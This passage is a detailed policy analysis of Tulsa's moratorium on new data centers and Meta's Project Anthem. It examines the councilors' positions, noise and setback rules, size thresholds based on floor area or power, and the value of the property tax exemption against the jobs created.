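Meta confirmed its role at an invitation-only event at The Vista at 21, a downtown venue several miles from the site. The speakers included Governor Kevin Stitt and Gary Demasi, Meta's vice president of data center development. Demasi said east Tulsa had the right combination of energy supply and other factors, according to KJRH's *META TO TULSA*. Mayor Nichols did not attend.

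About a dozen protesters gathered outside the invitation-only event. Bellis had an invitation but stayed with them, as did Dutton, Native News Online reported. Bellis said the community was still waiting for answers and meaningful engagement. Morgan held a sign that read "Meta profits billions off destruction of our community," and said the event showed that the developers did not care about the community's consent.

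When Bengel came out, several protesters accused him of "selling them out." In a story published by the Tulsa Flyer, The Oklahoma Eagle reported that Bengel saw himself as a scapegoat and quoted his reply that the project had "been in every media outlet." Residents at the March 18 meeting did say they had been hearing about it since 2024, but news coverage could not resolve the protesters' complaint about the company, because residents who wanted to ask how the operator ran its other data centers did not officially know who it was until April 21.

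They also had no public meeting where they could ask questions. Bellis said Meta had given councilors the runaround and had not agreed to any public meetings beyond those with local organizations, according to KJRH's *Councilor critical, mayor silent on Meta's Tulsa AI data center announcement*. Meta told the station that it tried to be a good neighbor and worked with local partners, and pointed to a new website with construction updates and hiring information. A website can tell people about the schedule, but it is a poor substitute for a meeting where they can ask follow-up questions and hear one another's. Meta did not say in its statement whether it would hold one.

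Meta (2026) announced a grant to Eastside Rise, a local partner organization, for projects such as community gardens, public art and home repairs in the east Tulsa neighborhoods around the site. Harmon rejected the company's community announcements as "bribes or manufactured consent." Such grants could help residents, especially by paying for home repairs in a neighborhood of older houses, but they do not address the data center's effects on noise, water or bills.

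### Morgan's questions and her proposed ordinance

After Meta identified itself, Morgan sent a list of questions to a company official who had been dealing with the community. In one, she asked whether Meta would "assume financial responsibility when this facility makes housing values lower" near the data center. She told Mummolo that she had received no answer after two weeks. FOX23 also asked Meta about her questions and had not heard back when it published the story. Nobody had shown that home values would fall, and Meta's lawyers would be unlikely to let it accept open-ended liability. Meta could still have said that, or told her what it knew about home prices near its other data centers.

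Morgan also planned to ask the council for a cumulative impact ordinance, which she said would give residents more oversight of the zoning process. Such ordinances generally require officials to consider a project's effects together with the pollution and other burdens an area already has. She did not say in the interview how Tulsa's version would work. An ordinance that applied only to rezonings would not cover phase one or any other land already zoned light industrial.

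## What the councilors wanted and why

The council passed the pause unanimously, but its members wanted different things from it. Jackie Dutton would have kept new data centers out of Tulsa indefinitely, while Christian Bengel supports hyperscale data centers. Most of the others who gave reasons wanted better zoning rules but disagreed about how long companies should wait for them.

Bellis, Bengel, Lakin, Decter Wright and Vanessa Hall-Harper were already on the council when it approved Project Anthem's tax exemption in 2024, going by the terms of office in the Tulsa Flyer (2026) election guide. The other four councilors joined in December 2024. They included Dutton, the council's firmest opponent of data centers, who therefore never voted on phase one's zoning or incentive.

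### Rules before more applications

Bellis said in KJRH's *Council directs Tulsa planning office to re-evaluate data center zoning* that data centers could be built "by right," meaning without a council vote, in many parts of Tulsa. She wanted to steer them to appropriate places, and she thought the city's natural resources could support only so many. The companies were also racing each other, so a city that wrote rules at its usual pace could finish after the applications had come in. Orr reported that Bellis compared the industry to 18th-century print culture and the internet, which also grew faster than regulators could follow.

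Her stated goal was "reducing harm and maximizing benefit" from the AI industry, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026), and she did not ask for a ban. She told The Frontier that the pause would succeed if the new code distinguished data centers by type and size, made companies reduce their impacts and limited where hyperscale centers could be built. She also wanted to know how many data centers the region's water and power could support. She called the pause a good first step and said the state and federal governments needed broader policies.

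Bellis also made a political argument, telling KJRH that opposition to data centers crossed party lines and united urban and rural residents, and that some farmers were turning down offers of 30 times what their land was worth. Refusing that much money is a stronger sign of conviction than signing a petition, but it doesn't show how data centers affect people living nearby.

Decter Wright, who represents parts of south Tulsa, also wanted time to fix the code, but she put more weight on keeping the city attractive to industry. She hoped the work would take less than 365 days but wanted "at least the time experts need to inform us," KJRH reported. She called the council business-friendly and said Tulsa needed to diversify its economy.

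### Dutton's objection to where data centers go

Dutton objected mainly that developers were putting data centers in Tulsa's more underserved communities. She argued that her own district in the northeast and Hall-Harper's in north Tulsa would suffer most. She also said the economic data did not show that data centers raised revenue "for the city as a whole," and that nobody knew how they would affect the residents nearby, the Tulsa Flyer reported.

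If she is right about the pattern, better zoning may not fix it. Rules that keep large data centers away from houses would push them toward big industrial tracts, and those tracts may be in the same parts of the city.

The data centers' locations partly support her complaint. In February the only large industrial data center in Tulsa proper was Hewlett-Packard's, on the far north side near Owasso, according to KJRH. Project Anthem is on the far east side, and neither is in midtown or south Tulsa, the areas that Bellis and Lakin represent. But Project Anthem is in Bengel's district, not Dutton's or Hall-Harper's, and large open sites would attract developers to the edges of the city regardless of who lived there. Her complaint does not depend on anyone's motives, though, because the neighbors would hear the same noise.

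Bengel had a similar grievance but reached the opposite conclusion. He told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) in January that people in east Tulsa felt the city did not care about them, and he had defended Project Anthem's incentive in 2024 as a way to bring development there. While campaigning for reelection in July, Dutton complained that the city had spent too little on infrastructure in District 3, and she wanted a community center and library facilities there (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). A billion-dollar data center could help a neglected area only if enough of the money is spent there.

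Dutton voted for the nine-month moratorium. An indefinite one would have been an awkward way to act on Dutton's view, because a moratorium is supposed to last while a city writes rules, and one with no end is a ban in practice. It would also have stopped the kind of small data centers that Tulsa has had for years.

### Lakin's 90 days and the signal to business

Lakin agreed that the code was inadequate. He told The Frontier that companies could build data centers next to neighborhoods or existing businesses, and that the pause gave the city time to fix that. He also valued the investment, property taxes and franchise fees the industry could bring. An electric utility pays franchise fees to a city, and they grow as customers use more power.

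Lakin objected to the moratorium's length. A company comparing sites might drop a city where it could not apply for a year, and he worried about losing businesses that benefit from hyperscale data centers as well as the data centers themselves. Morgan reported that some councilors wanted a shorter pause to avoid signaling that Tulsa was "closed for business." Lakin also expected a deadline to focus people's efforts. He told Bellis that ninety days would give people time to do their work, and that the council could extend the pause if they did not finish.

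There is little evidence on whether the moratorium discouraged developers, as Lakin worried it would. Public Radio Tulsa reported that it caused Project Anthem's developer to withdraw the phase two rezoning request, even though the council had exempted the request. If so, Lakin had reason to worry. But city staff had also recommended denying the request, and Native News Online attributed the withdrawal to community backlash. Meta still went ahead with phase one.

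Companies that disliked Tulsa's pause could build elsewhere. Maranon reports in *Tulsa leaders consider pause on new data centers as debate grows* that Muskogee County, to the southeast, had recently approved two more Google data centers. But Oklahoma City, its suburb Edmond and Broken Arrow soon had pauses too, and all three extended them in November.

A 90-day pause would have seemed less forbidding to companies only if they believed it would end on time. Two places that tried one did not finish in 90 days. Cleveland adopted a renewable three-month ban (WYSU, *Columbus City Council considers data center regulations, including water usage requirements*, 2026). By October, a council member said the city needed 90 more days to write its rules (Castele, *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers*, 2026). Sedgwick County, Kansas, which includes Wichita, added 55 days to its 90-day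 pause after residents asked for more time (OK Energy Today, *County leaders in Wichita extend their data center moratorium*, 2026).

Tulsa would have had the same trouble. In August the Planning Office expected to deliver its final recommendations in November, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported. A 90-day pause renewed for 90 days at a time would have expired on June 23, September 21, December 20 and March 20, 2027. The council would have needed four renewals to reach March 31, when councilors now expect to finish the rules, compared with one for the nine-month pause. Headlines about each extension would probably have made Lakin's proposal more harmful to the city's reputation with business, which was his own concern, than a single longer pause.

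Frequent renewals would have forced planners to explain their progress to a council that was about to vote. The 60-day reports were a weaker check, since the Planning Office fell behind on them. But if the council missed a deadline or a renewal vote failed, companies could have applied under the old code. That risk was probably small, since councilors in Broken Arrow renewed their six-month pause unanimously (Potter, 2026, *Moratorium banning data center construction in Broken Arrow extended another six months*).

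A renewable 90-day moratorium could have given Tulsa the same legal protection as a nine-month one, but only if the council kept voting to renew it, and companies would have been less sure when they could apply.

### Bengel's vote and Archie's alternative

Bengel voted yes. In February, he had warned against "knee-jerk reactions" and said the city should not "constantly move the goalpost" on projects already built to scale, Orr reported. He also told the Tulsa Flyer that he did not want to open "the floodgates," especially given the possible ecological impacts. These positions are compatible, since someone can back one large data center without wanting several more before the city knows how to handle them. Bengel also wanted the projects to create jobs and not just take up space.

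His objection to new rules is harder to reconcile with what he said earlier. In August he told the Tulsa Flyer that "you can't target a specific industry." But in March he had called data centers "an animal all its own" and said the city should create a zoning code for them, according to Maranon. Zoning codes routinely treat a scrapyard differently from a bakery, so a separate category is not unfair in itself. His objection would be stronger against a rule that held data centers to a stricter noise limit than equally loud factories. The council could avoid that by setting the same limit at the property line for every industrial use. Bengel was also wary when officials discussed a decibel limit for data centers. He said he did not know what the figure meant, which is a good reason to bring in an acoustics expert.

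City memos that the Tulsa Flyer obtained in February show that Project Anthem's developer had also asked for changes to the noise and nuisance ordinance, and that staff refused. Tulsa's planners said they had not known enough about the city's first big data center and "were told there wouldn't be off-site impacts," Orr reported. A company can fairly expect the city to stick to the rules it approved, but that expectation is weaker where the rules depended on assurances about noise that the planners no longer trust.

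By August, Bengel was skeptical of the Planning Office's first recommendations and wanted to see Project Anthem's effects before the pause expired. The data center was not due to be completed until 2028, so Tulsa could observe only the effects of construction during the pause. If Bengel meant the effects of the data center once it was operating, the pause would have to be longer than anyone on the council except Dutton had called for.

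Anthony Archie, whose district covers parts of west and southwest Tulsa, wants the city to evaluate each application separately. He told the Tulsa Flyer that Tulsa has small data centers all over the city and that hyperscale ones affect its resources much more. His approach would let officials consider each project's equipment, water source and neighbors instead of judging it by category.

The council could not judge applications individually on the light industrial land that worried Decter Wright, because it has no vote there. It would first have to change the code to require a hearing for large data centers. Companies would then have less certainty about the outcome, which is what Bengel complained about. Officials who looked at one project at a time could also approve several that together used too much water or power. Bellis's interest in regional capacity addresses that problem, and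 the city could combine the two approaches by setting an overall limit and holding a hearing on each large project within it.

### The other councilors and the mayor

News coverage of the vote does not explain the positions of Hall-Harper, Karen Gilbert or Carol Bush. Dutton spoke about the effects on Hall-Harper's district, but those remarks do not show what Hall-Harper thinks. Gilbert chairs the council and represents part of east Tulsa. When the Tulsa Flyer asked her in January about her priorities for the area, she talked about street repairs, sidewalks and code enforcement. Bush did not run for reelection in 2026.

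After the first reading, Bellis told KJRH that not every colleague was on board, but she did not name the doubters. Their votes two weeks later show that they could accept the shorter pause with both phases of Project Anthem exempt, though they may still have opposed the original draft.

Bellis, Lakin and Bengel, who held the main positions on data centers, all ran unopposed in the August election, so voters in their districts could not choose a candidate with a different view.

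Mayor Monroe Nichols took no clear public position that spring. After he missed Meta's announcement on April 21, a city spokesperson told KJRH that Nichols could not comment on the data center until further notice because he was focused on his annual budget presentation, which he gave the next evening. The presentation could explain why he missed the event, but it hardly explains an open-ended silence. Negotiations over the project had begun well before he took office, and he may not have wanted to defend or criticize an agreement he inherited. However, the Tulsa Flyer reported that Erran Persley, the top economic development official in his administration, spoke at the announcement.

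### Whether the exemption was fair

The case for exempting phase one was strong. The council had rezoned the land and granted the tax exemption, and the developer had started building on the basis of those votes. By late April the project's $25 million of public infrastructure was complete, according to KJRH. Halting permits then would have punished a company for relying on the city and given other companies less reason to trust an agreement with Tulsa. The developer might also have sued, since courts in many states let a developer finish under the old rules once it has obtained permits and done substantial work. Bellis did not contest this. She had said in February that the zoning review was not meant to immediately change existing projects.

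Phase two had a much weaker claim because its land was still zoned agricultural and the council had approved nothing there. Lakin told The Frontier that letting projects in the pipeline continue was an important consideration. The money a developer spends preparing an application under the published rules is a good reason to give it a hearing, but does not by itself justify building permits for 375 more acres under a classification the council had just voted to reexamine.

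The pause exempted both phases of Project Anthem, the only major project in the pipeline by Morgan's count, so it stopped no large data center that anyone knew about. It did not cover the project that Bob Townsend, a neighbor across the street from phase one, objected to. The pause still served Bellis's main purpose, which was to keep new companies from applying under the old rules.

The council also kept its power to vote on the rezoning for phase two, so it could have refused the expansion, but it would have had to decide before the Planning Office finished its work. Oklahoma City's council made that kind of decision in the fall on the Beltline Energy rezoning.

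### Waiting when the information may never be complete

Before the first reading, Bellis said that "we might never get a full picture" because the industry was changing so fast. That could be an argument against a pause, since waiting another nine months may achieve little if the city will never know enough.

Her reasoning makes more sense given that companies would keep building under the 2024 code if the city put off new rules until the industry settled down. The council also set the pause to end when it adopted new zoning rules. It could adopt workable rules without knowing everything about data centers and revise them later. A data center built too close to houses could stand for decades, while the city could easily relax a rule that proved too strict, although a company that had gone elsewhere might not come back.

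Some useful information arrived during the pause. Bellis had hoped to learn from a study by the Cherokee Nation, whose task force had published a report by late August. By then, the Planning Office had proposed separate size categories for data centers. Bellis called that proposal a good start but said the city also needed to consider water and electricity use.

Her argument is weaker as a reason for repeated extensions. In August she told the Tulsa Flyer that the council could always extend the pause if it needed more information. Anyone who expects the information to stay incomplete could use that reason to justify every extension, and the pause could become the indefinite halt that Dutton wanted. The fixed target of March 31, 2027 for adopting rules guards against this better than a promise to keep studying, if councilors keep to it.

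### The factual questions

Many of these disagreements depend on facts. The dispute between Bellis and Bengel, for example, depends on how much noise and vibration reach the nearest homes and how far they travel. Bellis thinks the city was wrong to classify large data centers as having no off-site impacts, while Bengel doubts that anyone in Tulsa yet knows enough about the noise to regulate it.

Dutton and Lakin disagree about public revenue. Both could be partly right, because a data center can pay substantial taxes and fees without much of the money reaching the city government or the neighborhoods around it. When KJRH asked in April whether Meta would pay its promised contributions over time, Bellis said it was unclear.

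The case for Bellis's plan to limit how many hyperscale data centers the region accepts depends mostly on power and water. A limit makes sense if supplies are tight or if other customers would have to pay to expand them. If the companies can pay for all the extra capacity and the region has enough water, the main remaining reasons for a limit are noise and location.

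## Noise, distance from homes and the zoning code

Tulsa's zoning code allows data centers on light industrial land on the assumption that neighbors will not notice them. Bellis told The Frontier that this was "not what we're seeing" with hyperscale data centers. If she is right, the 2024 zoning amendment put them in the wrong class. Whether neighbors notice a data center depends mostly on how much equipment it has, how well the operator muffles that equipment, and how far away the nearest homes are.

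### Where the noise comes from and how to measure it

Most data center noise comes from cooling equipment and backup generators, according to *Listening & responding*, a page where the small city of Linn Valley, Kansas, answers residents' concerns about data centers. Cooling equipment hums steadily, which is most noticeable at night when there is less traffic. Generators are louder but normally run only during power failures and scheduled tests. Some facilities run on diesel generators instead of connecting to the grid, and the city says these facilities can be much noisier. Its draft rules would require a grid connection and limit generators to backup and testing.

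Bengel was understandably puzzled by a proposed decibel limit, because the scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, but most people hear it as roughly twice as loud. At the same distance from the listener, ten identical fans are 10 decibels louder than one, and a hundred are 20 decibels louder than one.

That arithmetic helps explain how the city could have been right about its older data centers but wrong about new ones. A server building with a few rooftop cooling units may be hard to hear from across the street. A campus with a hundred times as many such units could sound up to four times as loud, though spreading them over a large site would reduce that somewhat.

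A decibel limit also has to specify where and how inspectors measure the sound. Linn Valley proposes to measure at the property line, where the sound will usually be louder than at a house farther back. Many noise rules use a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, because people hear it less well. That works for most noise but can understate a low hum that carries through walls. A limit on the hourly average can allow a loud ten-minute generator test, and a limit on the loudest moment does little about a constant drone. Tulsa would probably need more than one kind of limit, with a stricter limit at night.

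The public debate in Tulsa has mostly lacked such numbers. Neither Miller's February memo to the council nor the Tulsa Flyer's August article on the planners' first report includes a sound reading from an operating data center. Bellis's claim about hyperscale data centers is plausible, but she gave The Frontier no measurements to support it.

### The developer's request and the planners' admission

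Project Anthem's developers asked the city to change its noise and nuisance rules, but staff refused. Orr reported that Bellis called the request "a big flag" that a data center could affect people living nearby.

Her inference is reasonable, since a company that expected nobody to hear its building would have little reason to ask for different noise rules. But the Tulsa Flyer, which obtained city memos about the request, did not report what changes the developers wanted. They may have been worried about construction, which often involves early starts and concrete pours at night, or wanted an exception for emergency generators, which are loud but seldom run. Either request would be weaker evidence of how loud the finished data center would be day to day than a request to raise the general limit.

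Construction went ahead even though staff refused the developers' request. The developers may have concluded that they could comply with the existing rules, perhaps with quieter equipment or better enclosures, or they may have decided to risk complaints and fines. The Tulsa City Council had already amended the noise ordinance once while the project was in the works, in the summer of 2024. That amendment clarified and updated definitions, but there is no sign that it was connected to the developers' request.

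Staff's refusal to loosen the noise and nuisance ordinance matters to people across the street from phase one because the ordinance is one of their few protections. New zoning rules may never apply to a project that the city has already approved. If staff had agreed, the neighbors could have lost the ordinance's protection before the data center opened.

The planners admitted in February that they had been told to expect no off-site impacts, and added that they had been concerned about the noise. Orr did not report who gave them the assurance or whether it was in writing. The developers are the most likely source, because they knew what equipment they planned to install.

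The admission reflects worse on the city's process than on Project Anthem. Nobody has shown that the assurance was false, because the data center is not yet running. But the city classified data centers as a use that neighbors would not notice, even though the planners had doubts about noise at the time. It could have asked for an acoustic study, in which an engineer uses the noise ratings of the planned equipment to predict the sound level at nearby homes before construction starts. The city could then check the prediction after the data center opens.

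Tucson, Arizona, adopted its first rules for large data centers on August 5, 2026. The city's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) requires noise studies and sound screening, sets separation distances, and provides for a public hearing on each proposal. The mayor and council passed the rules 6-1 after a year of public meetings and consultation with technical experts.

### The Planning Office's first report

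Tulsa's planners proposed in their first report to divide data centers into three classes by floor area: small (up to 20,000 square feet), medium (20,000 to 100,000) and large (more than 100,000). Data centers under 5,000 square feet could still go in certain office and commercial spaces. Large ones could go only in industrial zones meant for activities with moderate to substantial adverse environmental effects, the Tulsa Flyer reported.

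This follows the direction the council set in February, when KJRH reported that the review might move data centers from the low-impact class to a moderate one. The trade publication Industrial Info Resources describes the medium-impact class as covering industry whose noise, vibration and light reach beyond its property. A new class changes where a company can build, and often whether the council gets a vote, but it does not make a data center quieter.

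Under the planners' proposal, the main gain for residents would be a council vote. A company that bought light industrial land for a large data center would have to ask the council to rezone it before building, which would address Decter Wright's concern about such land.

A rezoning to a heavier class would remain in place even if the company dropped its plans, leaving the land open to other industries that the class allows, some of them possibly worse neighbors than a data center. The council could avoid this by creating the separate data center category that Bengel suggested in March, which could allow a data center without also allowing a foundry.

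The Tulsa Flyer did not report whether a company could build by right on land already in the heavier zones or would need a hearing. If it could build by right, people near those zones would be in the same position as people near light industrial land are now. The City of Tucson's draft, *Community Meeting Large-Scale Data Centers Zoning* (2026), would not allow large data centers by right in any zone. It would also count a data center as large from 50,000 square feet, half of Tulsa's threshold.

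The case for allowing large data centers by right in heavy industrial zones is weaker, even with strict noise limits. The argument for it is that companies would know in advance where they could build, and that a hearing would add little if the nearest homes were a mile away. Tulsa could require a hearing only for data centers within a certain distance of homes.

The planners also proposed to raise the setback from 250 feet to 1,500 feet, though the Tulsa Flyer's wording could instead mean a range, with 250 feet for some data centers and 1,500 for others. An increase is the more natural reading, but a range would make more sense for the smallest data centers, because it would be hard to put a 4,000-square-foot server room in an office district and keep it 1,500 feet from every home.

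The Planning Office intended to issue further reports in August and October before making its final recommendations. The figures in the first report are best treated as an early draft, because the available evidence does not show what the later reports contain or whether the planners kept the three size classes and the 1,500-foot setback. According to Tomlinson, new zoning and planning regulations for large data centers were under consideration by December 2, so councilors evidently had proposals by then.

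### What a longer setback would change

Suppose a site has the same area as phase one, 340 acres, but is a square with homes all along one edge. Each side would be about 3,850 feet long. A 250-foot setback would rule out building on about 22 acres, leaving about 318. A 1,500-foot setback would rule out about 133 acres, leaving about 207.

The real phase one site has a different shape from the one in the illustration, and its neighbors are not all along one boundary. If the homes in the illustration stood 300 feet back from the edge, the 1,500-foot setback would leave about 234 acres. With homes along two adjoining edges, it would leave about 127 acres. The company could probably still use the land within the setback for trees, ponds or parking, depending on how the rule was written.

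Even 207 acres, or about 9 million square feet, is enough for a very large data center, so a hyperscale developer would lose a good deal of flexibility but could still build. A smaller company might be unable to build at all. On a square site of about 52 acres, which measures 1,500 feet on each side, homes along one edge would leave nowhere to put the building. A one-story data center with just over 100,000 square feet of floor covers less than three acres, yet it would need a site many times that size. The rule could therefore favor the biggest campuses, which worry residents most.

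The noise reduction from distance is easier to estimate for a single machine than for a data center campus. In open air, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it would be about 16 decibels quieter at 1,500 feet than at 250 feet, or roughly a third as loud. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly, by as little as 3 decibels per doubling, which would make the difference about 8 decibels. A large data center would probably fall between the two. Wind, hills and air temperature also affect how far sound carries.

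The proposed 1,500-foot setback would noticeably reduce noise, but distance alone might not be enough. A campus with a hundred times as much cooling equipment as an older data center could be up to 20 decibels louder, and increasing its distance from homes from 250 to 1,500 feet would reduce the noise by at most 16 decibels. The Tulsa Flyer did not report how the planners chose 1,500 feet. Without a target sound level, they could not tell whether that distance was too short for a noisy data center or longer than necessary for a quiet one.

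A decibel limit addresses noise more directly than a setback does. A company could meet it with distance, sound walls, enclosures or quieter fans, whichever was cheapest on its site. But the city would have to enforce the limit for as long as the data center operated, and a company that had already spent a billion dollars would fight hard against an order to shut down its cooling. The city would need to check a setback only once, on the plans. Linn Valley lists both among the conditions it can impose, along with limits on generator testing hours, and Tulsa has good reason to combine them too.

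The setback rule, as reported, applies to the data center, so neither the old distance nor the proposed one clearly prevents someone from building houses beside a data center after it opens. If Tulsa wants to keep homes at that distance, it will also have to control what is built on the land in between.

### Floor area as a guide to impact

The Tulsa Flyer objects to the size classes because a small AI data center can use more energy than a much larger warehouse. This shows that floor area is a poor way to compare data centers with warehouses, but it does not settle whether floor area can separate small data centers from large ones.

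Figures from Charlotte, North Carolina, allow a rough test. In a June presentation on its own moratorium, the city listed the floor area and expected power capacity of four proposed data centers (City of Charlotte, 2026). The last two columns of the table show the ratio of those two figures and the class each data center would fall into under the Tulsa planners' proposal.

| Charlotte project | Floor area (square feet) | Expected power (megawatts) | Watts per square foot | Class in Tulsa's first report |
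|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Tower | Up to 40,000 | 3 | 75 at full size | Medium at full size |
| Digital Uptown | 165,000 | 12 | 73 | Large |
| AREP Powerhouse | 1,250,100 | 300 to 500 | 240 to 400 | Large |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | 2,340,000, excluding offices | 400 | 171 | Large |

Floor area separates the two smaller projects from the two hyperscale ones, but it works badly within Tulsa's large class, where Digital Uptown would face the same zoning as Digital Moore's Chapel, which would use about 33 times as much power. It also ranks the two biggest projects unreliably, since AREP Powerhouse has little more than half the floor area of Digital Moore's Chapel but could end up using more power.

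At 400 watts per square foot, a building just under 100,000 square feet would use nearly 40 megawatts, more than three times as much as Digital Uptown, and still count as medium. The spread among the four proposed projects is wide enough to support the Tulsa Flyer's objection, though four projects in one city are a small sample and their owners may build something different.

Power indicates heat better than floor area does, and more heat usually requires more cooling equipment. Oklahoma City based its exemption on power, setting it at 75 megawatts so that businesses with small data centers of their own could keep applying, Oklahoma City Free Press reported. At the power densities in Charlotte, a 75-megawatt data center could measure between about 190,000 and about 1 million square feet.

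A 75-megawatt threshold would be far too high for a noise rule in Tulsa, since the combined power of Digital Uptown and American Tower would be only a fifth of that. The City of Savannah, Georgia, proposed a moratorium that would cover data centers of 10 megawatts or more. It also proposed to bar the conversion of warehouses and large industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet.

Floor area still has practical advantages. City staff can measure it on a plan, and it stays the same when an operator replaces old servers with ones that use more power. Under a power threshold, a company could get a permit for a 9-megawatt data center and raise its capacity years later without adding a room. The city would need regular figures from the operator or the utility and a rule for what happens when a data center exceeds the threshold.

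Companies could also get around a floor-area limit if it applied to each building separately. Ten buildings of 99,000 square feet would each count as medium, even though the campus would total 990,000 square feet. The code's current definition covers a "facility or facilities," which gives the city a basis for counting the whole campus, but the new rules should make that explicit.

The city could meet Bellis's request to consider electricity as well by classifying a data center as large if it exceeded either a floor-area threshold or a power threshold, which would include a compact building full of AI servers. The city would use these classes to decide where companies can build, but it would still need a decibel limit to control noise, because two data centers that use the same amount of power can have cooling systems that differ in loudness.

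### Waiting for Project Anthem

In March, Bengel argued for involving the right people and warned against "making a change, just for the sake of making a change," the Tulsa Flyer reported. He later argued for seeing Project Anthem's effects first, and the lack of public sound measurements gives that argument some support. The council would be choosing a setback that could take up more than a third of a site, and Project Anthem will eventually provide better local evidence than any estimate.

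If the moratorium ended before Project Anthem was completed in 2028 and the old zoning code stayed in place, other companies could build data centers on light industrial land before the city knew whether Project Anthem was too loud. A quiet result would show only that Meta's design works at that distance from homes, and another company might use noisier equipment closer to them.

Tulsa could get noise measurements within weeks instead of waiting two years. An acoustics consultant could take readings by day and by night at several distances from Hewlett-Packard's data center in north Tulsa and Google's at Pryor. Neither would be a perfect match for a new AI data center, but the readings would give the city a better basis for a setback than having no measurements.

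The council could also adopt rules now and commit to reviewing them a year after Project Anthem opens. To make that review useful, the city should measure the sound around the 11th Street site before the servers and cooling equipment start up, ideally when construction crews are not working. Without those readings, neighbors and Meta could disagree about how much of the noise was there before.

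## Jobs, taxes and the value of the tax exemption

Project Anthem's noise would mostly affect people living nearby, while its taxes would support schools and public services over a wider area. In KJRH's *Project Anthem* (2024), nearby resident Sharon Hale wished the data center would bring more permanent jobs but expected it to be good for the school system. Two years later, speakers at the March 25 council meeting complained about low long-term job creation, Morgan reported.

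### The exemption and who shares the tax

The incentive district the council created in 2024 exempts Project Anthem from 85 percent of its property tax for 25 years. The exemption covers new investment in buildings and business equipment, including servers. According to Bryan, city planning documents suggested that the remaining 15 percent could raise $36 million over that period. After that, the owner would pay the full tax.

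Under the agreement published by the City of Tulsa (2024), six bodies share the 15 percent: the city, Wagoner County, its health department, a fire district, Catoosa Public Schools and the career-training district Tulsa Tech. It is unclear how much of the $36 million each would receive. School districts usually collect the largest part of Oklahoma property tax, so Catoosa's schools will probably get the most. The state reduces a district's aid as some kinds of local revenue rise, so the schools' net gain may be smaller than the amount they receive.

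The city's share is likely to be small. Oklahoma cities can generally use property tax only to repay bonds and pay court judgments, and they rely on sales tax for police, parks and other daily services. The $36 million averages $1.44 million a year over 25 years for all six bodies combined.

That is still much more than the tax on farmland would be. Governor Kevin Stitt called the project "a strong source of tax revenue for the local school system" in the Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Meta Breaks Ground on New $1 Billion Data Center in Tulsa*. His description is right if the site would otherwise have been an empty field, but not if it would have had a data center taxed at the full rate.

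KJRH's *Money for Meta* reports that the company will pay the city $62.5 million in lieu of taxes, to be spent on infrastructure in the area. Added to the $36 million, that would bring the total to $98.5 million. But only KJRH has reported the payment, and the state's announcement leaves it out, though it lists Meta's other contributions in some detail. The city should publish the amount and the payment dates.

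### What the exemption is worth

If $36 million is 15 percent of the tax, the full tax is $240 million and the exemption is worth the remaining $204 million. The table also shows these amounts if the tax rises in proportion to the $1 billion that Meta now expects to spend.

| | City's estimate, $800 million project | Scaled to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full property tax over 25 years | $240 million | $300 million |
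| Tax paid (15 percent) | $36 million | $45 million |
| Tax excused (85 percent) | $204 million | $255 million |
| Tax excused per permanent job, if there are 50 | $4.08 million | $5.10 million |
| Tax excused per permanent job, if there are 100 | $2.04 million | $2.55 million |

Based on the city's estimate, the exemption averages about $163,000 a year per job if the project creates 50 jobs, or $82,000 if it creates 100. The Tulsa City Council gave the expected average wage as $63,000 in 2024, and Maranon put it at about $65,000 in March 2026. The excused tax per job would exceed the average wage even with 100 jobs. This is a poor bargain if permanent jobs are the only benefit, but the project's supporters count several others.

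The $204 million may also be too low. The full tax of $240 million averages $9.6 million a year, or 1.2 percent of $800 million, so the city's figure roughly corresponds to taxable property that keeps that value for 25 years. Servers lose value quickly, but operators replace them, and the servers can be worth far more than the building. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of a $100 million building with $400 million of servers.

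Meta's announced $1 billion may not include all of the data center's servers. The state puts the data center at more than 2 million square feet, so Meta would be spending less than $500 per square foot. If most of that is for construction, counting the servers could make the exemption several times larger. The 15 percent that Meta pays would also come to more money, so the public bodies would collect more than $36 million but give up much more than $204 million.

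Meta has a much larger tax break in Mason County, Kentucky, worth about $50 million a year according to *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks* (Bailey, 2026). The city estimates that Tulsa's tax break averages $8.2 million a year. The two projects may differ in size and tax rates, so the difference does not show that Tulsa made a better deal, but it is a reason to recalculate the exemption once the servers are in place.

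### Whether the company would have come anyway

The $204 million is a loss to the public only if Meta would have built in Tulsa without the exemption. City staff predicted in 2024 that it would go elsewhere. If they were right, the taxing bodies gained $36 million and gave up nothing they could have collected.

Comparing revenue with and without the exemption gives a rough test of that prediction. The public bodies expect $36 million with the exemption. Without it, they would collect $240 million if the company came and nothing if it did not. The exemption raises more property tax on average only if the chance of the company coming without it was below 15 percent. Adding the $62.5 million that KJRH reported would raise that threshold to about 41 percent. Counting the jobs and other benefits would raise it further, and counting the cost of public services for the site would lower it.

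In the state's announcement, Meta vice president Gary Demasi credited Tulsa's infrastructure, energy, workforce and local partners, and did not mention taxes. Those advantages would have existed without an exemption. But his statement does not settle whether the exemption mattered to Meta's decision, because a company has little reason to publicly credit a tax break while protesters are outside.

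A smaller exemption might also have been enough. With a 50 percent exemption, the public bodies would have collected $120 million, based on the city's estimate, which is $84 million more than they now expect. The evidence does not show whether the city tried to negotiate a smaller exemption.

A nearby project suggests that some developers will accept paying more. Beale Infrastructure agreed to contribute $180 million over 25 years in lieu of taxes for a data center complex in Claremore, subject to permits, according to KJRH's *$100 MILLION to a school district*. That is five times Project Anthem's $36 million, though the Claremore complex may also be worth more. Residents there could at least see how much of the total each school district would receive, with $100 million for Sequoyah Public Schools and $26 million for the neighboring Oologah-Talala district.

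### Why the job and activity figures differ

In 2024 the city expected the company to employ about 50 people directly. Maranon still gave that number in March 2026, but in April the state announced about 100 operational jobs. Neither Meta nor the city has publicly explained the increase. The data center may have grown along with its budget, or the new figure may include guards, cleaners and maintenance workers employed by contractors. If it does, both numbers could be right, but the wage published for the original 50 jobs might not apply to the other 50.

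The city required the company to invest at least $800 million, while the 50 jobs appear in the coverage only as a forecast. The councilors should know whether the agreement sets a minimum number of jobs and what happens if the company misses it.

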